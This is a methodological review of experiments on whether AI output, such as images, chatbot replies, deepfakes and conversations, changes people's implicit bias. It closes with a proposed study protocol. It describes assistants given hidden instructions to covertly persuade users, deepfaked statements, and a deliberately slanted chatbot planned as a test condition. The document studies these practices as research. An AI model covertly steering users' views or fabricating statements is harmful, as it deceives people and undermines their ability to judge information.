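The abstract makes the results look more favorable than the full paper does. According to the abstract, in "Studies 1 and 2", people who saw counter-stereotypic output had significantly lower implicit bias than people who saw only gender-neutral output. In Study 2, however, that difference was not significant (p = 0.246). The significant difference in that study was between people who saw counter-stereotypic output and people who saw no AI output. The abstract mentions Study 3 only for a survey of people's preferences and omits its IAT result.

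The paper's title is accurate only in a narrow sense. Most people would take "biased AI outputs" to mean stereotyped ones, which had no detectable effect. Pictures biased in the opposite direction did seem to lower implicit bias scores, but only in one of the three studies.

The article also gives no results on whether any change lasted. Sim and colleagues retested some participants from Study 1 about ten weeks later, but they mention this only in a footnote and leave the details to an online appendix.

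The paper suggests that designers could build image generators that challenge stereotypes. One reason to hesitate is that only 4 per cent of participants in Study 3 preferred counter-stereotypic pictures when asked to choose a policy. Forty-four per cent preferred pictures that reflect the real numbers of women and men in each job, and 32 per cent preferred equal numbers.

### Effects that appear only in some groups of people

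Kiritchenko and colleagues tested arguments from ChatGPT instead of pictures. Some gave facts that contradicted a stereotype, and others pointed out that anyone can have the trait in question. Participants rated the two kinds 64 and 63 out of 100 for effectiveness on average, but neither significantly changed the average IAT score. The margin of error for each comparison is a Cohen's d of about ±0.16, so the study could easily have missed a small effect like the 0.11 from Sim's pictures.

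The replies were also a poor match for the test. They dealt with emotional stability, science, assertiveness, driving and dependence, whereas the IAT was about family and careers. The closest was the factual reply about dependence, which mentioned women's share of the American labour force.

The researchers then divided participants by sex and age. They report these differences between people who read the factual replies and people who read only about neutral topics:

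| Participants | Implicit bias after factual replies | p |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone over 35 | Lower | 0.01 |
| Women over 35 | Lower | 0.03 |
| Men over 35 | Lower | 0.08 |
| Men of all ages | Lower | 0.08 |
| Women aged 35 or under | Higher | 0.09 |

Kiritchenko and colleagues describe all five differences as significant, although only two meet the usual threshold of 0.05. Some economists accept 0.10, but that doubles the number of false positives, which is a serious problem with this many comparisons.

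The article shows average IAT scores for nine sets of people: everyone, men, women, the younger half, the older half, and the four combinations of sex and age. For each set, readers can compare three groups with the neutral group, which makes 27 comparisons. If nothing that people read had affected anyone's score, we would still expect:

27 × 0.05 = 1.35 results below 0.05

27 × 0.10 = 2.7 results below 0.10

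The researchers report two and five. That is a little more than chance would produce on average, but the five results are far from independent because the groups overlap. The over-35 group consists almost entirely of the women over 35 and the men over 35, and many of the men in the all-ages group are also over 35. If the older people who read the factual replies happened to have low scores, that accident could produce four of the five results. One common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.002 here, and none of the results comes close to meeting it.

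A significant fall among older people and a non-significant rise among younger ones don't show that the two groups responded differently. To show that, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects, using an interaction test. Kiritchenko and colleagues don't report one for age. It might well have been significant, since the effects went in opposite directions, but age would still have been one of several possible ways to split the participants.

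The age cutoff is also partly arbitrary. The researchers chose 35 because it is a common boundary and close to the median age of 37, but a cutoff of 37 or 40 would have put some people in the other group and could have changed the results. To their credit, they had planned from the start to study how age and sex affect the response, rather than looking for subgroups only after a disappointing main result.

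Sim and colleagues tested whether certain characteristics changed the effect of the pictures on IAT scores. Their first two studies show how unreliable findings of such interactions can be. The table gives the p-value for each interaction.

| Characteristic | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often people use image generators | 0.029 | 0.160 |
| Age | 0.798 | 0.038 |
| Gender | 0.272 | 0.061 |

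The characteristics that mattered significantly in one study did not in the other. The article still lists as one of its main contributions the finding that counter-stereotypic pictures had a particularly strong effect on older adults and frequent users.

Older people seemed more responsive in both Kiritchenko's experiment and Sim's second study, so an effect of age is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a new, preregistered study. The results for gender conflict. In Sim's second study, women's scores were lower after counter-stereotypic pictures (d = 0.32, p = 0.040) and men's were not, whereas in Kiritchenko's experiment the replies seemed to affect men more than women.

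### Frequent users and sexist views

In both of their studies, Sim and colleagues also found that frequent users of image generators tended to express more sexist views. In Study 2, frequency of use correlated at 0.19 with openly endorsing the stereotype about brilliance and at 0.21 with hostile sexism. The researchers describe these results as "only correlational", but they write that the association may be a sign of long-term consequences of repeated exposure.

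Nobody assigned these people to use image generators often or rarely, so the correlation can't show which came first. People with sexist views may be more attracted to the tools. Men endorsed the stereotype more than women did and scored higher on hostile sexism, so if men also use image generators more, that alone would produce a correlation. Controlling for sex and age would address the most obvious alternative explanations, but not other differences between frequent users and other people.

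In Study 1, the part of the research that could show cause and effect, the pictures people saw had no significant effect on how strongly they endorsed the stereotype about brilliance (p = 0.415). This result doesn't support the idea that stereotyped pictures make people more sexist, but it covers only one sitting, so it doesn't rule out a gradual effect over months. The correlation also concerns openly stated views, not hidden attitudes.

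### Attitudes to a stranger

AI output can greatly change people's IAT scores when it is about someone they have never heard of. In *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*, Hughes, Fried and colleagues report seven preregistered studies with 2,558 participants. Each participant watched or listened to an unfamiliar man called Chris, who said either very good or very bad things about himself. Some recordings were genuine, and others were deepfakes in which AI imitated his face or voice to make him appear to say things he had never said.

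The table gives the difference between people who heard the good statements and people who heard the bad ones, in units like Cohen's d.

| Recording | IAT | Stated attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine video | 1.37 | 2.60 |
| Deepfake video made from his other recordings | 1.16 | 2.24 |
| Deepfake video made with footage of someone else | 1.36 | 2.35 |
| Deepfake voice | 1.41 | 3.21 |

These effects are more than ten times as large as the pooled effect of Sim's pictures, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Sim and colleagues compared counter-stereotypic pictures with neutral ones, whereas Hughes and colleagues compared praise with condemnation and had no neutral recording. If praise and condemnation moved people equally far in opposite directions, each moved them by about 0.6 to 0.7.

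That is still a large effect, most likely because Chris was unfamiliar to participants. Like other quick changes in attitudes to strangers, it provides little evidence about whether AI can change people's associations with women or men.

Deepfakes changed IAT scores 97 per cent as much as genuine recordings did, with an interval from 76 to 121 per cent. The effect came from what Chris appeared to say, and AI contributed only the ability to invent the statements.

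People openly said that they liked or disliked Chris, so the resulting attitudes were not hidden. Their stated attitudes differed even more than their IAT scores. Recognising the deception made little difference to the effect on the IAT, which was 1.37 among participants who correctly identified a recording as a deepfake. Warnings about biased autocomplete did not protect people either.

### Conversations with chatbots

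Participants in these experiments looked at prepared pictures, read prepared replies or watched recordings, but none had a real conversation with an AI. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that used an IAT or another indirect test to compare people who had talked with a chatbot with a control group. The closest studies from 2026 measured something else. Claims that such conversations change hidden attitudes therefore have no direct evidence behind them.

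*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people discussed moral questions with a chatbot that tried to change their judgements. Of these, 47 took part in a follow-up. The outcome was a direct rating of how immoral something was. The chatbot argued for a lower rating if someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale, and for a higher one if it was below. Regression to the mean would tend to move ratings the same way even if the arguments had no effect. Participants also talked with a neutral chatbot about other subjects, and this comparison condition lets the researchers estimate that movement.

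*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment that comes closer to everyday use. It measured political opinions rather than implicit associations, and eight weeks of covert persuasion changed those opinions little. Participants also rated the statement "I felt like the assistant was trying to persuade me". This is a better check on whether they noticed the persuasion than asking whether an AI's text seemed balanced, as the autocomplete studies did.

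*Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) measured how quickly people responded to gender-related statements and how far they agreed with them. Knowing that some of the content came from AI had no overall effect on either measure. Response times alone don't make the study a test of hidden attitudes. It examined people's reactions to the statements themselves, so it can't show whether reading them changed an association afterwards.

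Manfredi et al. (2026) have published a plan for a study of repeated conversations. Seventy White university students will talk with an AI-powered 3D assistant every day for three days. Some will have an assistant that looks Black and others one that looks White, and the researchers will measure the students' attitudes towards Black and White people before and after. Three days of contact is an improvement on a single session. But if the students are split equally, each group will have 35 people, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.67, or 0.58 if the before and after measurements correlate at 0.5. Earlier attempts to change implicit bias rarely had effects that large, even immediately afterwards.

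## Designing a study that could settle the question

A randomised study of whether talking with a chatbot changes hidden attitudes would need thousands of participants, which is feasible. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models.

That trial and several later ones dealt with most of the practical problems that a study of implicit bias would face. The researchers preregistered their analyses and usually had the control group talk with a chatbot too. But the trials mostly measured opinions by asking people directly. A few also measured behaviour, and none reports an indirect test. Researchers who study hidden attitudes can copy many of these methods but shouldn't expect effects of the same size.

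### Choosing the exposure

Researchers can show everyone the same AI output or let each person talk with a live model. Fixed output is easier to control and suits a claim about particular content, such as a set of pictures. A claim about chatbots needs live conversations, because these affect people more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent. But no two participants in live conversations see the same text, so researchers must check the transcripts to know what they have tested.

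Researchers also have to decide whether to make people discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tried both approaches in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their study, 3,160 American voters first used a custom-built assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed it. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued with them about basic income. The hidden instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36.

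The assistant with hidden instructions raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject come up. Forced exposure therefore measures the effect of a slanted conversation, while free use measures the effect of a slanted product, including how rarely the slant appears. An estimate for the people who met the argument is:

effect on those exposed = effect of assignment ÷ increase in exposure

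The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those additional people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07. This assumes that the instructions had no effect on anyone who never encountered the argument. The effect is still only a fifth of that of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation with the slanted assistant, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

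Low exposure also makes a study expensive. If only half of the participants encounter the slant, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many people. After five weeks, only a third of Velez and colleagues' treated participants had encountered the argument, so the team added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Every group got the same additions, which kept the comparison fair but made use of the assistant less natural. It makes sense to start with one forced session, which is cheap and shows whether an effect is possible, and to pay for weeks of free use only if that session changes scores.

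Results from one model and one prompt may not hold for others. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, the issue and the style of argument. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for those simply told to be persuasive. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. Researchers should therefore randomly assign participants to several models and several wordings of the prompt, and report the exact versions used.

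A company may update a model halfway through a study. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the version where the provider allows it, and by logging the date, version, settings, hidden instructions and full text of every conversation. They should also assign people to all groups every day, so that an update affects each group equally. If they tested the slanted chatbot in March and the neutral one in April, they couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the slant or from an update.

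Researchers also need to check the slant itself. Velez and colleagues wrote instructions for and against basic income that differed only in the words for the position, but 65 per cent of people met the arguments in favour and 56 per cent met those against. In other experiments, chatbots playing a typical Republican or Democrat answered an opinion questionnaire, and both gave more extreme answers than real party supporters.

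### Comparison groups

Those chatbots come from five preregistered studies with 3,960 participants. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested whether Americans feel warmer towards the other party's supporters after talking with a chatbot that represents them. In one study, 679 Democrats spent ten minutes talking with a "Republican" chatbot, debating cats and dogs with a chatbot that avoided politics, or playing Space Invaders. They then rated their warmth towards Republicans from 0 to 100. The average was 29.2 after the "Republican" chatbot, 17.0 after the cats and dogs debate, and 17.1 after the game.

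The cats-and-dogs conversation is a neutral-AI control. It rules out the explanation that people felt warmer because they had enjoyed a chat, practised typing or spent ten minutes with a novel tool. The game is a test-only control, since its players used no AI, and it shows that the neutral conversation did not shift ratings by itself. The game also took as long as the conversations. A test-only group that goes straight to the questions may be less tired or bored than the others, so a filler task of equal length is better than no task.

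Other differences remained. People who talked to the "Republican" chatbot spent ten minutes thinking about Republicans while playing the part of a non-partisan policy researcher. Either the topic or the role could have affected their ratings, whatever the chatbot wrote.

Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, partly solved the problem of reminding only one group of participants about the subject. In three of the groups, White Americans talked with GPT-4o about immigrants from Latin America, and the chatbot stressed a shared American identity, a dual identity or the differences between immigrants and other Americans. The control group talked with it about technology, but first read and answered the same opening question about immigration as everyone else. A study of slant can go further by including a balanced conversation about the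 same social group. If scores are higher after the slanted conversation than after the balanced one, merely thinking about that social group can't explain the difference.

The headline claim that AI is to blame for a change in people's attitudes also implies that the same content would have had less effect on them without AI. To test this, researchers can add a group in which each person reads an article made from the transcript of someone in the slanted group. Psychologists call this a yoked control.

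Another option is to replace the chatbot with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against human persuaders who ranged from online workers to world-champion debaters. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the elite debaters did. Its lead was still 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against it, but fell to zero when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. Its advantage therefore probably came from the amount of information it gave, which the researchers would not have discovered by comparing only the unrestricted AI with humans.

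| Comparison group | Rival explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral-AI control | Using a chatbot changed the scores, whatever the subject | People were thinking about the social group |
| Balanced conversation about the same group | Thinking about the group changed the scores | The same arguments would have worked without AI |
| Same content as an article | Reading the arguments was enough | The conversation mattered for some reason other than AI, such as its length |
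| Test-only control | The neutral conversation itself shifted scores and made a poor baseline | Everything about the slant |

### What to measure

Researchers should use two indirect tests, such as the Implicit Association Test and the affect misattribution procedure, and also ask participants directly about the same social groups. Without the direct questions, they can't tell whether the chatbot changed attitudes that people would not have reported.

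The study should also measure behaviour separately, because persuading people and getting them to act can take different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) offered 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Talking with a persuasive AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

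The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18. This is weak evidence on its own, because with only eight strategies the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The first experiment is more convincing. Prompts to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but they increased signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others.

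The choice of behaviour matters because a drop is hard to detect in something few people do. Jeboda and colleagues counted how many of three organisations that help immigrants each participant asked to receive emails from. The average was only 0.26, so a slant against immigrants could hardly have reduced it. Lira Luttges and colleagues used a choice that divided people more evenly. Participants chose to spend three minutes either talking with a real supporter of the other party or contemplating their own death, and they had to do whichever they chose. After a neutral conversation, 61 per cent chose to talk, compared with 67 per cent after a conversation with a chatbot that represented the other party (p = 0.025).

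The behaviour should also involve the same attitude as the indirect test. For an IAT on age, participants could decide whether an older or a younger person with similar qualifications gets a small paid job. The researchers would have to honour at least some of the choices so that the decisions have real consequences.

Even if both the IAT scores and the choices change, one need not have caused the other. Jeboda and colleagues found that two of their conversations made people less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group, and that people who were less inclined to do so were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf. They reported a statistically significant indirect effect through this change. But they randomly assigned only the conversations, so existing sympathy for immigrants could explain why people who saw them less as a separate group were more willing to act. The indirect effect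 was also no longer significant under the researchers' original rules for excluding participants.

### Demand effects, awareness and the order of tasks

Participants are less likely to guess the hypothesis if the social group is one subject among several. Jeboda and colleagues presented their experiment as research on how people talk with chatbots about "randomly chosen topics". Researchers can also measure attitudes a week or two beforehand, among unrelated questions, so that participants don't connect the two sessions.

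To estimate how much participants' guesses about the study's aim could affect their scores (the demand effect), researchers can tell one random subgroup that they expect scores to rise and another that they expect scores to fall. If the two subgroups' scores barely differ, a demand effect is unlikely to explain a larger difference between the main groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as a demand effect, in which participants say what researchers want to hear. In their contest between AI and expert persuaders, the AI's effect was 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation and 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later. Their argument is a good one for the 1.9 points that lasted, but the other 11 could be persuasion that wore off, a demand effect or some of each.

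Researchers who want to claim that people didn't notice the slant should ask every group about it, because some people call any chatbot biased. When Velez and colleagues did this, users of the slanted assistant agreed slightly more than the control group that it was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). For a chatbot that argued openly, the differences from one that talked about autumn were 1.28 and 1.55 standard deviations. The hidden slant was much less obvious than open argument, though not completely invisible.

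Noticing a slant does not necessarily protect people from it. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. About half of those with a slanted chatbot recognised it as biased, and their opinions moved as much as those of the people who didn't. But each of these two groups had only about 100 people, and they may have differed in other ways, such as their interest in politics. To find out whether awareness changes the effect, researchers have to choose at random whom to make aware, for example by warning half of the participants.

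Indirect tests should come early because the chatbot's effect on them may fade within minutes. But their labels show participants which social groups the study is about, and that could influence a later choice between people from those groups. Participants can therefore make a short behavioural choice first, then take the two indirect tests in random order. After that, they answer direct questions about the groups, and finally questions about the chatbot's bias and the purpose of the study.

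### Dropout and exclusions

Random assignment makes groups alike only if researchers analyse everyone they assigned. Jeboda and colleagues recruited 851 people and analysed 658. They asked participants after the conversation what the chatbot had mainly talked about, and had planned to exclude anyone who answered wrongly. In the control group, 2 per cent answered wrongly, compared with 65 per cent of the people whose chatbot had stressed a shared American identity. Many of the latter thought it had argued for a dual identity. The researchers then accepted that answer too, which cut the failures in that group to 35 per cent.

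The final groups ranged from 132 people in the shared-identity condition to 197 in the control group. The study excluded people who misdescribed the message, and those who remained may have been more attentive or more receptive to it, so the groups were no longer certain to be alike. The transcripts offered a better check. Two coders who did not know the conditions read them and confirmed that the chatbot had followed its instructions in about 98 per cent of the shared-identity conversations. If transcripts show that participants received the intended message, researchers don't need to exclude those who misdescribe it. Attention checks should come before random assignment, when they can't affect the groups differently.

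Less obvious rules can cause the same problem. The three-group study of warmth towards Republicans excluded people for reasons that included switching browser tabs more than twice during the task. This left 198 people with the "Republican" chatbot, 244 with the cats-and-dogs chatbot and 237 with the game. If each person was equally likely to end up in any group, an imbalance this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. That is weak evidence of a problem, but readers could judge it better if papers reported exclusions for each group.

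Some participants will also drop out on their own, and a chatbot that insults a social group may drive away those who would have resisted it. In two of the four experiments with expert persuaders, dropout differed significantly between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues responded by calculating Lee bounds, the most and least favourable results that the missing people could have produced.

For example, suppose 96 per cent of a control group finish but only 90 per cent of the slanted group do, and the slanted group's average D-score is 0.07 higher. Then (96 − 90) ÷ 96, or about 6 per cent, of the control group's finishers would have left if they had met the slanted chatbot. We don't know which ones, but removing the lowest scorers would raise the control average by about 0.05, and removing the highest scorers would lower it by as much. The true difference therefore lies between about 0.02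 and 0.12, before allowing for chance. The method assumes that the slant never persuades anyone to stay who would otherwise have left.

A six-point gap in dropout therefore creates uncertainty almost as large as the effect we would expect. It is better to prevent the gap by making every task equally long and paying well for the last session. Velez and colleagues paid ten dollars for their final survey, and 81 per cent of each group completed it. They also checked whether the same kinds of people had stayed in each group, since people can leave at equal rates but for different reasons.

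### Following people up

The persuasion experiments give some idea of how fast stated attitudes return to where they were:

| Experiment | What people rated | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 11% |
| Velez and colleagues, preliminary test | Views on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
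| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political issues | 5–10 months | 14% |

The differences in the table may come from the subject, the length of the conversation or the way researchers measured attitudes. With another method, better suited to the many people who rated Republicans near zero, about 21 per cent of the change in warmth remained after a week.

IAT scores have tended to return to normal within days, so a single follow-up after a month would not show how quickly an effect faded. One test after about two days and another after several weeks would show whether an effect fades quickly, slowly or not at all. To test at more points without wearing people out, researchers can randomly assign each participant to one of several follow-up dates.

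If an immediate effect of 0.2 falls to a fifth of its size, an ordinary two-group study without a pretest needs about 9,800 people per group to detect what is left. A smaller follow-up can rule out a large lasting effect, but not a small one. Researchers should run the follow-up even if the first result is disappointing. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after their experiment ended but cancelled it because the initial effect was small, so nobody knows whether that effect lasted.

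### Deciding beforehand what would count as an answer

A preregistration should name the main outcome, the groups to compare, the rules for excluding people and the statistical model. It should also say whether the test is one-sided, meaning it can detect an effect in only one direction. Velez and colleagues' effect of 0.034 was significant on the one-sided test they had registered (p = 0.025), but a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.05. They also listed six departures from their plan, including a check they ran after seeing preliminary results. A list like this lets readers judge each change.

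Researchers should also state the smallest effect that would matter to them. For a short conversation, a Cohen's d of 0.10 is a sensible threshold, since it is at the lower end of what earlier attempts to change implicit bias achieved.

With this threshold, a study can provide evidence that an effect is too small to matter, which an ordinary non-significant result can't do. In an equivalence test, researchers can reject effects of 0.10 or larger in either direction if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. They use a 90 per cent interval because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5 per cent error rate.

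In the persuasion experiments, for example, the effect of the hidden instructions has a 90 per cent interval of about 0.004 to 0.064, so it is statistically significant but too small to matter by the 0.10 standard. A week after the conversations with the "Republican" chatbot, the effect on warmth was not significant (d = 0.05). This does not show that there was no effect, because the interval, about −0.01 to 0.11, just fails to exclude an effect of 0.10.

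If the true effect is zero, the number of people that gives an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence is:

people per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,710

This is slightly more than a study needs to detect an effect of 0.10, so a study that can detect a small effect can nearly always rule one out too.

A study of implicit bias should name one subgroup comparison in advance, recruit enough people for it, and label all others as exploratory. Lira Luttges and colleagues found a significant effect after a week among the more extreme partisans (p = 0.007), but the test of whether extremity changed the effect was not significant (p = 0.11). After Jeboda and colleagues corrected for the many interactions they tested, only one remained significant, and it was in the opposite direction to their prediction.

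To check the analysis, other researchers need the data, which for an IAT means every response time and error, because D-scores alone don't show whether people became more cautious. Conversations are harder to share. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts from their contest with human persuaders. They withheld the rest because many contained personal details and because someone could use them to train more persuasive AI, but they released the measures calculated from them. Prompts and model versions raise fewer privacy problems, and other researchers need them to repeat the study.

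### A protocol for one claim

The following design would test whether a slanted chatbot raises its users' implicit bias against a group. The example group is older people, because an IAT and the affect misattribution procedure can both measure how favourably someone responds to older and younger faces.

| Group | Ten-minute task | People who finish |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted chatbot | Discuss work and ageing with a chatbot that portrays older people unfavourably | 2,000 |
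| Balanced chatbot | Discuss the same subject with a chatbot that gives both sides | 2,000 |
| Neutral-AI control | Discuss holiday plans with the same chatbot | 2,000 |
| Slanted article | Read an article made from a transcript in the slanted group | 1,000 |
| Test-only control | Play a simple game | 1,000 |

If about 5 per cent of people leave after assignment, as in the persuasion trials, the researchers need to assign about 8,400. The procedure is:

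1. Two weeks beforehand, everyone takes an IAT on age along with two on other subjects, and answers questions about several social groups. The researchers remove inattentive people at this stage.
2. Those who return are randomly assigned to a group. The researchers use three models with fixed versions and four wordings of each instruction, and coders who don't know the groups rate a sample of transcripts for slant.
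3. Participants choose whether an older or a younger person gets a real paid job. The researchers carry out one choice in ten, drawn at random.
4. Participants take the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure in random order. Just before the IAT, a random half predict their own score.
5. They rate their feelings towards older and younger people, then say what they think the study was about and whether the chatbot or article was biased.
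6. They repeat both indirect tests after two days and after four weeks.
7. The researchers explain the study and correct the slanted claims.

Leaving the correction until the end is an ethical problem, because 3,000 people would go four weeks without it. Velez and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that they might meet persuasive information, and this study would need the same warning. If an ethics committee found that insufficient, the researchers could explain everything after two days and give up the later test.

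The main analysis compares IAT scores in the slanted group with those in the neutral and balanced groups, adjusting for earlier IAT scores. It includes everyone who provides a score and analyses them in the group to which they were assigned. The claim is supported only if the slanted group scores significantly higher in both comparisons. If the two IATs correlate at 0.5, each comparison has about a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, and the same chance of showing equivalence if there is no effect. Comparisons with the smaller groups have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.09, as do the follow-up comparisons between the larger groups if 80 per cent of people return.

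The study could detect a shift of about 4.4 percentage points in the job choice. A changed association would probably shift choices by 1 point or less, so a significant result would more likely mean that the chatbot influenced the choice in some other way.

Researchers can't use this protocol to answer questions about everyday use. If only half of a slanted chatbot's ordinary users encountered the slant, and it affected them as much as it affected the protocol's participants, a study of ordinary users would need 8,000 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the average effect.

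In the table, "higher" means significantly higher, and "equivalent" means that the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

| Result | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| IAT scores are higher after the slanted chatbot than in the neutral and balanced groups | "One conversation with these slanted chatbots raised IAT scores on age." |
| The same, the second indirect test agrees, and a model of response times attributes the change to decision ease and not to caution | "One conversation raised implicit bias against older people." |
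| Scores are higher than in the neutral group but equivalent to those in the balanced group | "Discussing older people with a chatbot raised IAT scores, and the slant added little or nothing." |
| Scores rise after both the slanted chatbot and the article, and the two groups are equivalent | "The slanted content raised IAT scores about as much without a chatbot." |
| Scores are higher than in the neutral and balanced groups, but the slanted and neutral groups are also equivalent | "The chatbot raised IAT scores by less than the smallest amount that matters." |
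| The slanted and neutral groups are equivalent, with no significant difference | "One conversation did not change IAT scores by as much as 0.10 standard deviations." |
| The slanted and neutral groups are neither significantly different nor equivalent | "The study could not tell." |
| Scores are lower after the slanted chatbot than in the neutral and balanced groups | "The slanted chatbot lowered IAT scores", which contradicts the claim |
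| Ratings of older people worsen, while IAT scores are equivalent | "The chatbot changed what people say about older people, without a comparable change on the IAT." |
| More people choose the younger worker after the slanted chatbot than in the neutral group | "The chatbot changed whom people chose", but not "by changing their hidden attitudes" |
| IAT scores are higher, but people's predictions of their scores are equivalent to the neutral group's | "People did not foresee the change in their scores." |
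| IAT scores are still higher after four weeks | "The effect lasted at least four weeks." |
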